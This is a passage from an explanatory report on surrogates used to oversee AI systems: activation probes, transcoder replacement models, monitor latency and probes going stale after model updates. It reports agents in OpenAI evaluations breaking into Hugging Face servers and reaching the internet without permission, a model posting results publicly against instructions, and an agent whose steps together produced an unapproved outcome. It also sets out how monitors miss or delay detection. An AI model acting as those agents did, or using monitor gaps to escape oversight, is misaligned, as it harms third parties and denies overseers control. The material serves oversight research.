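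Ezaki and colleagues revised the surrogate to use separate predictors for balanced and other arrangements, froze it, and compared the original and revised versions with 44 new runs of the language model. The revised version's average error in how often agents moved was 0.057 lower, and its error in the population's final alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.013 lower. Some measured outcomes did not improve. The retest is good evidence for the repair because the new runs used different interaction strengths and had not contributed to the revision.

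How much a small error matters over a long run depends on whether the dynamics shrink it or amplify it. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, applies a standard bound. If each step adds an error of at most ε, and one step of the surrogate multiplies any existing difference by at most L, then after T steps the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 0.1 when L = 0.9 and 1 when L = 1. When L = 1.1, it is about 1,400, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

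Even without feedback, a surrogate's accuracy on single decisions can be a poor guide to its accuracy about a population. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) simulated how opinions spread when influential agents talk to others. The researchers trained five kinds of surrogate to predict whether an agent would agree, disagree or be neutral after a conversation. On the claim that AI automation will cause mass unemployment, the five scored between 0.75 and 0.77 per decision on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false cases and has a maximum of 1. But the share of conversations that changed an agent's opinion differed from the share under the language model by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points, depending on the surrogate, and the surrogates' order by this gap did not match their order by F1.

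A surrogate can predict individual decisions more accurately than another but get the totals more wrong. Suppose every agent has a 30 per cent chance of changing its mind. A surrogate that always gives the most probable answer predicts no changes, so it is right 70 per cent of the time but underestimates the share of agents that change by 30 percentage points. A surrogate that draws its answers at random with the correct probabilities gets the share right but matches only 58 per cent of individual decisions. Guan and colleagues recommend shortlisting surrogates by accuracy per decision, then choosing the one whose totals best match the language model's.

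Simulating more agents does not remove this kind of error. Guan and colleagues simulated a billion agents' opinions on the claim that the Earth is flat, using five different random seeds, and the standard deviation of each opinion's share never exceeded 0.006 per cent of its mean. But all five runs used the same surrogate, so they would share any bias in it. A better check was to vary the share of the language model's calls that the surrogate replaced, from none to all, in a 10,000-agent simulation. The opinion curves kept the same general shape throughout.

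Itkin asks when error does shrink with the number of agents, N. The surrogates are models with 2 to 12 parameters, fitted to a language model's decisions. The simplest prediction replaces the population with one average agent, and its error depends on what each agent perceives:

| What each agent perceives | Error as N grows |
|---|---|
| One signal shared by everyone | Falls as 1/√N |
| Its own independent misreading of the signal | Falls as 1/√N, but levels off if the response is curved |
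| A misreading shared within its community | Levels off, at a height that depends on the number of communities |
| Only its neighbours in a network | Depends on the network, and may grow |

Curvature matters because the agents' average response differs from the response of an agent that perceives the average signal. Suppose half the agents perceive a price signal of 1 and work with probability 0.5, while the other half perceive a signal of 3 and work with probability 0.9. On average, 0.7 of them work. An agent that perceives the average signal, 2, might work with probability 0.8. The average-agent prediction is then 0.1 too high, regardless of the number of agents.

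Itkin tested these predictions with response functions fitted to the model DeepSeek. The function for spending was nearly straight, and all five predictions made beforehand held. The function for working levelled off sharply, and two of the five predictions failed because the error stayed at 0.018 as N rose from 100 to 3,200. Itkin traced the failures to curvature only afterwards, although the calculated effect of the curvature matched the error of 0.018. The simulated agents followed the fitted functions, so these tests measured the error from averaging but not any mismatch between the functions and DeepSeek. Itkin stored the predictions and results in one repository, so the records do not independently establish which came first.

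### Rudin's objection and Páez's defence

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to presenting imitations as explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that such an explanation must be wrong on some inputs, because if it always matched the original model, nobody would need the original. If it matches on 90 per cent of inputs, it is wrong on the rest, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

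Rudin adds that two models can give similar outputs but compute them differently. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a secret commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. Race mattered in their model even after they accounted for age and criminal history, and they concluded that it mattered in COMPAS too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a nonlinear way, which the linear model could not represent, so race may have had no separate role in the score. She would make the original model readable instead of fitting a surrogate to it. She contends that readable models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data has meaningful features, and cites a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that performs about as well as COMPAS.

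Páez defends very simple surrogates by arguing that they have a different purpose. Scientists learn from toy models, such as Boyle's law for the pressure and volume of an idealised gas and the Schelling model of segregation, even though these leave out most of the detail of what they describe. A short decision tree can likewise give non-experts a basic grasp of how a network generally behaves and help them judge how far to rely on it. Páez admits that toy surrogates differ from scientific toy models in an important way, because they describe another model rather than something in the world. Their success therefore depends partly on who uses them and what those users can do with them. Páez agrees with many criticisms of local explanations, and prefers surrogates of the whole network partly for that reason.

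Rudin's argument is strongest where someone needs the actual reason for a decision about a person, such as a defendant or a loan applicant. It also applies when an organisation plans to publish a linear surrogate as a guide to real outcomes. With enough data, a line fitted to a network's outputs can't predict outcomes better than the best line fitted to the outcomes themselves, so the organisation should fit the line to the outcomes. The argument has little force against the wing formula or the classifier that flags an agent's actions, because neither is meant to give the target system's reasons and people can tolerate a known rate of error in them. Her remedy of using a readable model instead doesn't help with an agent that writes software, because nobody has one that can do the same work.

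Páez's defence covers teaching, general descriptions of a system and decisions about how much to trust it. It doesn't extend to verdicts on individual cases, and it requires features that users recognise, such as income or age. The raw tokens of a prompt usually don't qualify. Even a toy surrogate has to be right about whatever its users will conclude from it. The flat line fitted to x·sin(x), for example, would lead them to conclude wrongly that x has no effect.

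## Surrogates that use a system's internal activations

An operator that runs a network on its own machines can record the activations as well as the inputs and outputs, which makes two more kinds of surrogate possible. A probe turns the activations into a score that the operator can use to trigger alarms. A replacement model is a copy of the network in which simpler, more readable parts approximate some of the original ones. Analysts use it to trace how the network reached an output.

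Both depend on how a transformer stores its intermediate results. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads these lists and adds something to them. The layer's attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its MLP then processes each token's list separately. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, each list has 8,192 numbers.

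### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θᵀa + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Here a is the list of activations at one layer, θ holds one coefficient per activation, and b is a constant. The analyst fits θ and b to labelled examples without changing the network's weights. The coefficients are specific to those weights, so the probe may become less accurate if the developer updates the network.

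Suppose the list has three numbers and the fitted probe has θ = (1.5, −2, 0.5) and b = −1. For a token with activations (0.8, −0.5, 2), the sum is 1.2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90. For a token with activations (0.2, 0.9, 1), the sum is 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.5 − 1 = −2, and the score is 0.12.

A text has many tokens, so the probe has to combine their sums. Suppose one token in a ten-token text has a sum of 5 and the other nine each have −1. The average is −0.4, which gives a score of 0.40, while the maximum gives 0.99. Averaging can dilute the effect of a single alarming token, while taking the maximum makes the score depend on one token alone. An attention probe uses a second set of coefficients to give each token a value, then raises e to each value and divides by the total to get the token's weight. If the alarming token has a value of 3 and the others 0, it receives 69 per cent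 of the weight. The weighted sum is then 3.1 and the score 0.96.

The probe adds almost no computation because the network already calculates the activations to reply. An attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for the network itself.

### What a probe can establish

Once the weights are fixed, the text determines the activations, apart from rounding, so they can't contain anything about a user's situation that the text lacks. But they can make the text's information much easier to extract. Suppose a bank transfer should change two records together, so a transfer is suspicious if exactly one record changed. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a changed record and 0 otherwise. No linear formula in x₁ and x₂ can separate suspicious transfers from normal ones with a threshold, because the scores for the two suspicious cases always have the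 same sum as the scores for the two normal ones. A network might contain the ReLU unit h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both records changed. Although h adds no information, a linear probe on x₁, x₂ and h can compute x₁ + x₂ − 2h, which is 1 for suspicious transfers and 0 for the rest.

Questions about the network's own behaviour are different, because two networks can respond differently to the same text. Whether an agent will delete a database depends on its weights as well as its prompt, and its activations reflect both. A monitor that reads only the prompt would need some information about the network to predict the deletion equally well.

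A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe detects. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs from its current activations, but the model doesn't need to plan ahead to produce them. A probe can still work well as an alarm when the network ignores the information it detects, but using the probe to explain the network's behaviour requires evidence that changing the activations changes the output.

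### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes can replace monitors that need much more compute. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to identify conversations in which the model's answers or actions could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice.

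OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data. It invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, then wrote messages that people in those situations might send, in four languages and a range of tones and lengths. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages whose ratings were middling or uncertain, leaving about 8,000. A classifier that only counted words labelled 88.9 per cent of the training data correctly, so a probe could have done well on it by learning little more than vocabulary. On the test data, however, a word-based classifier did far worse than the probe.

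The test data were about 6,500 texts from six existing datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical reports and social media posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these too, so the probe is a surrogate for GPT-4o's labelling. The researchers checked 20 texts from each dataset. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 87 per cent of the time and each other's 78 per cent of the time. They excluded ambiguous texts and made half of each test set high-stakes, which makes the test easier than monitoring a real service.

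The comparison monitors were language models with 1 to 70 billion weights, some prompted to judge the stakes and others fine-tuned (trained further) on the synthetic messages. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes text scores above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it detected 43 per cent of the high-stakes texts, while the best language-model monitor detected 55 per cent.

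The comparison with prompted models is less clear because the paper contains two sets of AUROC figures for them:

| Model | Probe on its activations | Prompted, first set | Prompted, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.970 |

If the first set is right, a probe on the smaller model is slightly better than asking that model directly, and a probe on the larger model is slightly worse. If the second set is right, the probe is worse for both models, by more than five points for the larger one.

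The probe saves the same amount of computation whichever set is right. A monitor with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many as the probe. That comparison assumes the activations already exist. Running Llama-3.3-70B up to layer 31 to obtain them would take about 54 billion operations per token, more than three times as many as the smaller monitor needs. An auditor examining old transcripts might have to do this if nobody had stored the activations. Prompting the large model might also take less computation if a question about the stakes were added to the end of a conversation it had already processed. McKenzie and colleagues mention this possibility but don't know how it would affect accuracy.

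Fine-tuning the probe on as few as 32 labelled texts from the intended setting improved it, and with more texts it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers did not fine-tune the language-model monitors on the same texts, so this doesn't show that probes benefit more from such data than language-model monitors do.

The probe's mistakes suggest that it still relied partly on vocabulary. It rated a message about using emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". A request for ways to harass people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. The probe did worse than nearly every language-model monitor on the mental-health posts, and the researchers don't know why. They also leave open whether activations can reveal any dangerous state that a monitor reading only text would miss.

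### Transcoders and replacement models

A probe's score doesn't show how the network arrived at its output. Reading the MLP units one by one seldom helps, because a single unit often responds to many unrelated concepts. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a more readable substitute called a transcoder. It receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units, and only a few are active at a time. Researchers call these units features. For an MLP input h, the transcoder calculates

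z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first line gives one number per feature, and f sets most of these to zero. In the second line, each active feature contributes a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, and the total ŷ approximates the MLP's true output y. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and y and usually adds a penalty for active features. A larger penalty leaves fewer active features to interpret but generally makes the approximation less accurate. Analysts label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely.

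*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a project at the AI company Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the transcoder's imitation of the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one, which shortens the chains an analyst has to follow. When the network had to complete the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1.

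A full replacement model swaps every MLP for its transcoder and leaves the attention heads working normally. Each transcoder's error changes the input to later layers. Later transcoders therefore receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, and their errors tend to grow.

The local replacement model avoids this by correcting the errors for one particular prompt. It takes four steps:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record the MLP outputs, the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each other token) and the scaling factors used to normalise the activations.
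2. Run the transcoders on the recorded MLP inputs, and subtract their outputs from the true MLP outputs. The differences are the error terms, one for each layer and token.
3. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the error term.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values.

The result matches the original network's output exactly on that prompt, however poor the transcoders are, because the error terms supply whatever they missed.

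An exact match on one input is little evidence of accuracy on others. For example, suppose an MLP computes x² and its transcoder computes 3x for positive x. At x = 2, the true output is 4 and the transcoder gives 6, so an error term of −2 corrects the output to 4. At x = 4, the true output is 16, but the transcoder with the same correction gives 10. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local version to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

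### Attribution graphs

Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors leaves only simple arithmetic between one feature and the next. Analysts can therefore draw the calculation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. For example, if a feature receives 1.5 and −0.5 from two earlier features and 0.4 from an error term, its value is 1.4. An analyst can see which features produced that value, but the 0.4 has no further explanation, because no edges lead into an error term.

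In one case study, the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the network completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph contained features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". These led to features for producing each word's first letter in the right position, which led to features for producing "DAG". A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

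Because attention is frozen, the graph includes the information that attention heads moved between tokens, but not why they moved it. "National" had little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affected the attention patterns, which the graph can't show.

A replacement model is easier to read than the target system but, unlike the other surrogates described so far, no faster. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, needed about four minutes to build a graph for one prompt on a model with 8 billion weights. Training the transcoders takes far longer. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 1 billion weights in 17 hours on eight high-end processors. These times are acceptable for investigating a deleted database afterwards, but the procedure is too slow to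 check an agent that issues a command every second.

### How often the replacement gives the same answer

Without corrections, the largest cross-layer transcoder for Anthropic's small 18-layer model matched the original model's most likely next token on 50 per cent of prompts. The prompts were random texts for which the original correctly predicted the next token with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the test left out the easiest cases. Small errors in each layer are enough to produce a figure this low. If each of the 17 imitated layers independently had a 4 per cent chance of changing the answer, the answer would stay the same through all of them half the time (0.96¹⁷ = 0.50).

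Figures from 2026 for other fairly small models look much better:

| Source | Networks | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Anthropic's 18-layer model | Same top token, without corrections | 50% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Same top token, corrections not specified | 97.3% to 98.7% |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Replacement score of the attribution graph | About 0.8 |

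These results don't show that replacement models improved from 50 to 98 per cent in a year. Mao and colleagues tested prompts about an agent's memory that ended partway through a structured reply. In one of the three tasks, the next token was the start of one of four commands (add, update, delete or none), which is usually much easier to predict than the next word of a random text. Each task had 50 prompts, so 98.7 per cent means 148 matches out of 150.

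It is also unclear from the description of this test whether the error terms were used. If they were, the match should have been exact apart from rounding, although the low-precision arithmetic in these experiments could have changed the answer where two tokens were nearly tied. If they weren't, the result would be surprisingly good, because Mao and colleagues used ordinary transcoders, which did worse than cross-layer ones when Anthropic's researchers compared the two. The difference therefore seems more likely to come from the choice of prompts or the use of error terms than from better transcoders.

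Draye and colleagues instead measured a replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through the graph to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. They also report a completeness score of about 0.95, which is the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The two figures are compatible because the losses compound along a path. If every node drew 5 per cent of its input from error terms, a four-step path would keep 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, of its influence. An example graph in *Circuit Tracing* has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. None of these scores is the probability that an uncorrected replacement model would give the right answer.

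### The proxy fidelity problem

Rudin's point about COMPAS, that similar outputs can come from different calculations, applies to replacement models even when their outputs match the original network's perfectly. A network might work out B from A and then C from B, while its replacement works out C directly from A. An analyst would not learn about B from the replacement. Cross-layer transcoders can create such shortcuts. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this, and Ameisen and colleagues say the graph is unfaithful to the extent that the original network relies on this reinforcement.

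A replacement model can contain features and circuits (groups of features that work together) that don't exist in the original, and can lack ones that do. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. Suppose investigators search a replacement model for a circuit that produces deception and find none. The original network may still have one, so they can conclude only that they didn't find one in the replacement. Barez and colleagues call that conclusion "far from a useful guarantee" in safety-critical settings.

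An incomplete search weakens the inference further. If investigators examine 30 per cent of a network's calculations, the circuit may be in the other 70 per cent. Barez and colleagues recommend that investigators state exactly what they searched, for instance by reporting that they found no such circuit among the features with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores.

Careful analysis of a small network can also produce the wrong explanation. In 2023, researchers published an account of how networks trained on group operations (a generalisation of arithmetic) reach their answers. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete.

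The proxy fidelity problem, like Rudin's objection, matters less when a surrogate is used as an alarm than when it is used as an explanation. Mao and colleagues used features from their graphs to identify which step of an agent's memory system had caused a wrong answer. They were right 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 73.1 per cent for a language model that read the records and 67.4 per cent for a probe trained on labelled examples. Those figures would be valid even if the graphs misdescribed the network's internal steps.

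### Testing the explanation by intervention

To test whether the original network uses a mechanism found in its replacement, researchers can change the relevant activations in the original and see how its output changes. Hanna and Ameisen did this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", to which Qwen-3 14B replies "an", as in "an accountant". The graph contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an" before the model had written the noun. Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an". When the model had wrongly failed to choose "an", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. The changes had almost no effect when the right word was "a", which is more common and which the model may choose by default. These results are good evidence that the model used the features to choose "an".

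Barez and colleagues propose a more systematic version called interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and an analyst thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. The analyst runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then replaces the activations that supposedly hold 1 + 2 in the first run with those that supposedly hold 4 + 5 in the second. The first run's output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or the analyst has chosen the wrong activations. The same test can compare a replacement's features with the original network, and training could reward replacements that pass it.

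Ameisen and colleagues made a broader comparison by applying matching changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, and their squared difference was about 40 per cent of the size of the effect. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the predicted size of an effect became much less reliable than its direction. The graph's ranking of which features affect which others had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching features off.

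Interventions therefore give much better support for a mechanism that investigators have found than for a claim that none exists. They can test only the candidates that the replacement model supplies. A harmful circuit might lie in the error terms, which the graph leaves unexplained, or in the attention patterns, which the analyst has frozen. It might also become active only on prompts that nobody tried. Switching off a feature can have no effect even when the network normally uses it, because another pathway may take over.

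Training a replacement to respond to interventions as the original does would reduce the risk of a false explanation, but only for the kinds of intervention and prompt used in training. Barez and colleagues also suggest looking for a theorem that limits how much a replacement's internal steps can differ from the original's when the reconstruction error is small. Such a theorem could justify some claims that a circuit is absent, but so far it is only a proposal.

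## Late answers and outdated surrogates

A surrogate that was accurate when fitted can still fail an overseer by answering late or becoming outdated. Latency is the time between an event in the target system and the overseer receiving the surrogate's answer. Staleness is the accuracy a surrogate loses because the target system has changed since the surrogate was fitted. A monitor that takes half an hour to report a deleted database has a latency problem, which faster hardware can reduce. Faster hardware would not help a stale probe, which may run instantly and still miss the deletion because the developer has fine-tuned the network since fitting the probe.

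### Where the time goes

Latency usually consists of computation, queueing and human review. Suppose a language-model monitor takes 20 seconds to read an agent's recent actions and raise an alert. Alerts from many agents reach a single reviewer at random, one every 6 minutes on average, and each takes 5 minutes to review on average. If review times vary as much as service times in Barton's queue, the average wait, measured in average gaps between alerts, is s²/(1 − s), where s is the average review time divided by the average gap. Here s is 5/6, so the wait is about 4.2 gaps, or 25 minutes. With the monitor's 20 seconds and the 5-minute review, the total is a little over 30 minutes. An agent that takes 10 actions a second will take about 30 × 60 × 10 = 18,000 more actions before the reviewer rules against it.

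A monitor ten times as fast would save 18 seconds. A second reviewer would cut the average wait from 25 minutes to about 1 minute, and the number of further actions to about 3,800. But if reviews took 5.7 minutes instead of 5, the average wait with a single reviewer would rise to 108 minutes.

Real queues can be much worse. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) notes that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. Developers can shorten the queue by filtering alerts before anyone reads them. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's filters pass about 50 agent transcripts a week to researchers. One person working 40 hours a week could spend 48 minutes on each. But the filters may also discard real attacks. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline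 Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions), but not how often those transcripts get past the later filters to a human.

Some harms take time to become recognisable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent whose steps each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded with a monitor that examines the whole sequence. However fast it runs, such a monitor cannot detect this kind of harm until the agent has taken enough steps.

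### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener raised the problem of latency in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they make, but argued that if understanding takes longer than the machine's task, their criticism comes too late to matter, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may already have hit the wall.

Wiener added that an off switch is not enough, because the person also needs the information to know when to use it. He compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen without superhuman speed if the owner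 learns about the sales too late.

Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene in time, people had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. Surrogates weaken this argument somewhat. A probe can flag an action even if nobody understands the network, and software can stop the agent as soon as the probe's score crosses a threshold. But the software is then acting on an approximation, and an operator who wants a person to confirm the flag before the agent is stopped still faces the delay Wiener described.

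### Reporting times in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives unusually specific targets for responding to suspicious model activity. Classifiers read the model's activations to score every token it produces, and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers.

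If both steps take their full 30 minutes, an agent taking 10 actions a second will take 36,000 actions between the time the system surfaces its activity and the time it is paused. The total delay also includes the time before the system surfaces the activity. The pause rule at least prevents the agent from continuing indefinitely while a difficult case stays open.

An incident before OpenAI announced these targets shows how much longer detection can take. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, on 11 and 12 July 2026. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents communicating and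 reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. A faster classifier would not have removed that delay, because somebody in the company already had the information.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That total is close to the 18,000 in the example above, but these actions came at an average of one every 22 seconds. At that pace, about 80 more actions would have occurred before a report that was 30 minutes late arrived, although some bursts may have been much faster than the average.

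Other published figures measure different delays. Srikumar and Nguyen report that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's August report covers events only up to 15 July, so outside readers learn of problems at least a month late. GovAI recommends that developers publish the time between an attack and its detection. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much an agent could do before its developer noticed.

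### When a faster, less accurate check prevents more harm

Suppose harm accumulates at h units a minute for T minutes unless someone stops it. A check has detection rate d and latency L, where L is shorter than T, and the operator can undo a share r of the harm done before the alarm. The average harm avoided or undone is

d × h × [(T − L) + rL].

The first term in the brackets is the time saved by stopping the agent, and the second is the earlier harm that the operator can reverse. Now compare a check that detects 60 per cent of cases after 1 minute with one that detects 90 per cent after 30 minutes. Assume that both have the same false-alarm rate, that h is 1, and that the harm would otherwise continue for an hour:

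| Share of earlier harm that can be undone | Fast check prevents | Slow check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 27.0 |
| Half | 35.7 | 40.5 |
| All | 36.0 | 54.0 |

The fast check is better if the operator can undo less than about a third of the harm. But even when nothing can be undone, the slow check is better if the harm would otherwise continue for more than 88 minutes, because its higher detection rate then outweighs its half-hour delay.

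An operator with a recent backup can restore most of a deleted database, so it may be worth waiting for the better verdict, but published information cannot be recalled. OpenAI reports that one of its models, told to post its results only to an internal channel, also posted them on a public site as part of a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the technique, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The consequences were mild, but the company could not have recalled a password or a customer's medical record either.

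If an action does irreversible harm as soon as it runs, only a check beforehand can prevent that harm, and the agent has to wait for the result. If each action and each check take a tenth of a second, the agent works at half speed. A 30-minute review before every action would be impractical. An operator can reduce the delay by checking in advance only the commands that would be hard to reverse.

Pausing an agent is usually much easier to reverse than the harm the agent might do. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks can pause a session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. It is therefore reasonable to pause on a fast, unreliable signal and wait for a better check, which is a simple form of cascade. Some pauses still interrupt users unnecessarily, and OpenAI has kept adjusting its monitor to reduce them.

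### Correcting with old information

Latency causes a different problem when the overseer makes continual adjustments instead of stopping the agent. Suppose an operator wants a group of agents to spend $1,000 a minute on computing. Let x(t) be the excess over this target at time t. Reports arrive τ minutes late, and the operator continuously changes the spending rate in proportion to the reported excess:

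dx/dt = −k x(t − τ).

The gain k sets how strongly the operator responds. Any positive k brings the excess to zero if there is no delay, but with a delay of τ, spending settles only if kτ < π/2 (about 1.57), a standard result in control theory. If reports arrive 30 minutes late, k must be below about 0.052 per minute, so the operator can correct at most about 5 per cent of the reported excess each minute.

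Suppose the excess has been steady at $100 a minute and the operator chooses k = 0.1. Ten minutes of cuts bring spending down to the target, but the reports still show an excess of $100 for another 20 minutes, so the operator keeps cutting and spending falls to $200 below the target. It reaches $250 below before the corrections reverse it, then rises to about $560 above it. Each swing is larger than the last. With k = 0.01, the excess falls steadily, but $17 of the original $100 remains after two hours.

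The limit comes from swings that neither grow nor shrink, so that x(t) = cos(ωt). The rate of change of x is then −ω sin(ωt), and the delayed correction is −k cos(ωt − ωτ). These match at every moment if ωτ = π/2 and k = ω, which gives kτ = π/2. The correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so a full cycle takes four times the delay, or two hours in this example. This analysis does not apply to an emergency stop, which the operator makes only once.

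The engineer Otto Smith proposed a way to offset such delays in 1957. In a Smith predictor, the operator runs a model of the system alongside it. The model gives an immediate estimate m(t) of the current excess, based on the corrections already made. The operator then responds to

m(t) + [x(t − τ) − m(t − τ)].

The term in brackets is the difference between the latest report and the model's value for the same past moment. In the example with k = 0.1, spending might reach the target after ten minutes while the report still shows a $100 excess. A correct model gives 0 for the present and 100 for half an hour earlier, so the estimate is 0 + (100 − 100) = 0, and the operator stops cutting. With a predictor, the cuts would shrink as the excess shrank, so spending would approach the target gradually. If the model is exact, the delay no longer limits k.

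An inexact model again limits how large k can be. If reports are 40 minutes late but the model uses 30, the operator mistakes some of the delay for a change in spending, and the swings grow once k exceeds about 0.15 per minute. That limit is still higher than the 0.039 per minute for a 40-minute delay without a predictor. The predictor also cannot account for events that the model leaves out. If an agent starts an expensive job on its own initiative, the operator learns of it only when the report arrives.

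The model in a Smith predictor is itself a surrogate. It may work well for predicting the effect of a spending limit, which is fairly regular, but an agent's next 18,000 actions are much harder to predict. The operator also has to update the model when the agents change, or its predictions will be based on how the old agents behaved.

### Probes fitted to an earlier version

Developers often change a network after fitting a probe to it. They may quantize it, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer resources to run, or fine-tune it for a new task. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates*, Duan (2026) tested how such changes affect probes that are not refitted.

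Duan trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it, with about 2 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 7 billion. Each probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt and was trained to detect one of four things: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them (the refusal-compliance probe). Duan trained the probes at six layers, repeated the training on five random subsets of the data, and then tested the unchanged probes after up to 12 different updates to each model.

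Five of the updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute because it leaves a weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, the version in the study would train 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Duan fine-tuned the models to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests, or to remove personal information. Duan kept the added product separate in three updates and merged it into the weights in three more. The seventh update applied LoRA to a quantized model, a combination called QLoRA.

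The full design had 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 test cells, each testing one probe after one update. Three kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells. Duan considered an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 large and a probe unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

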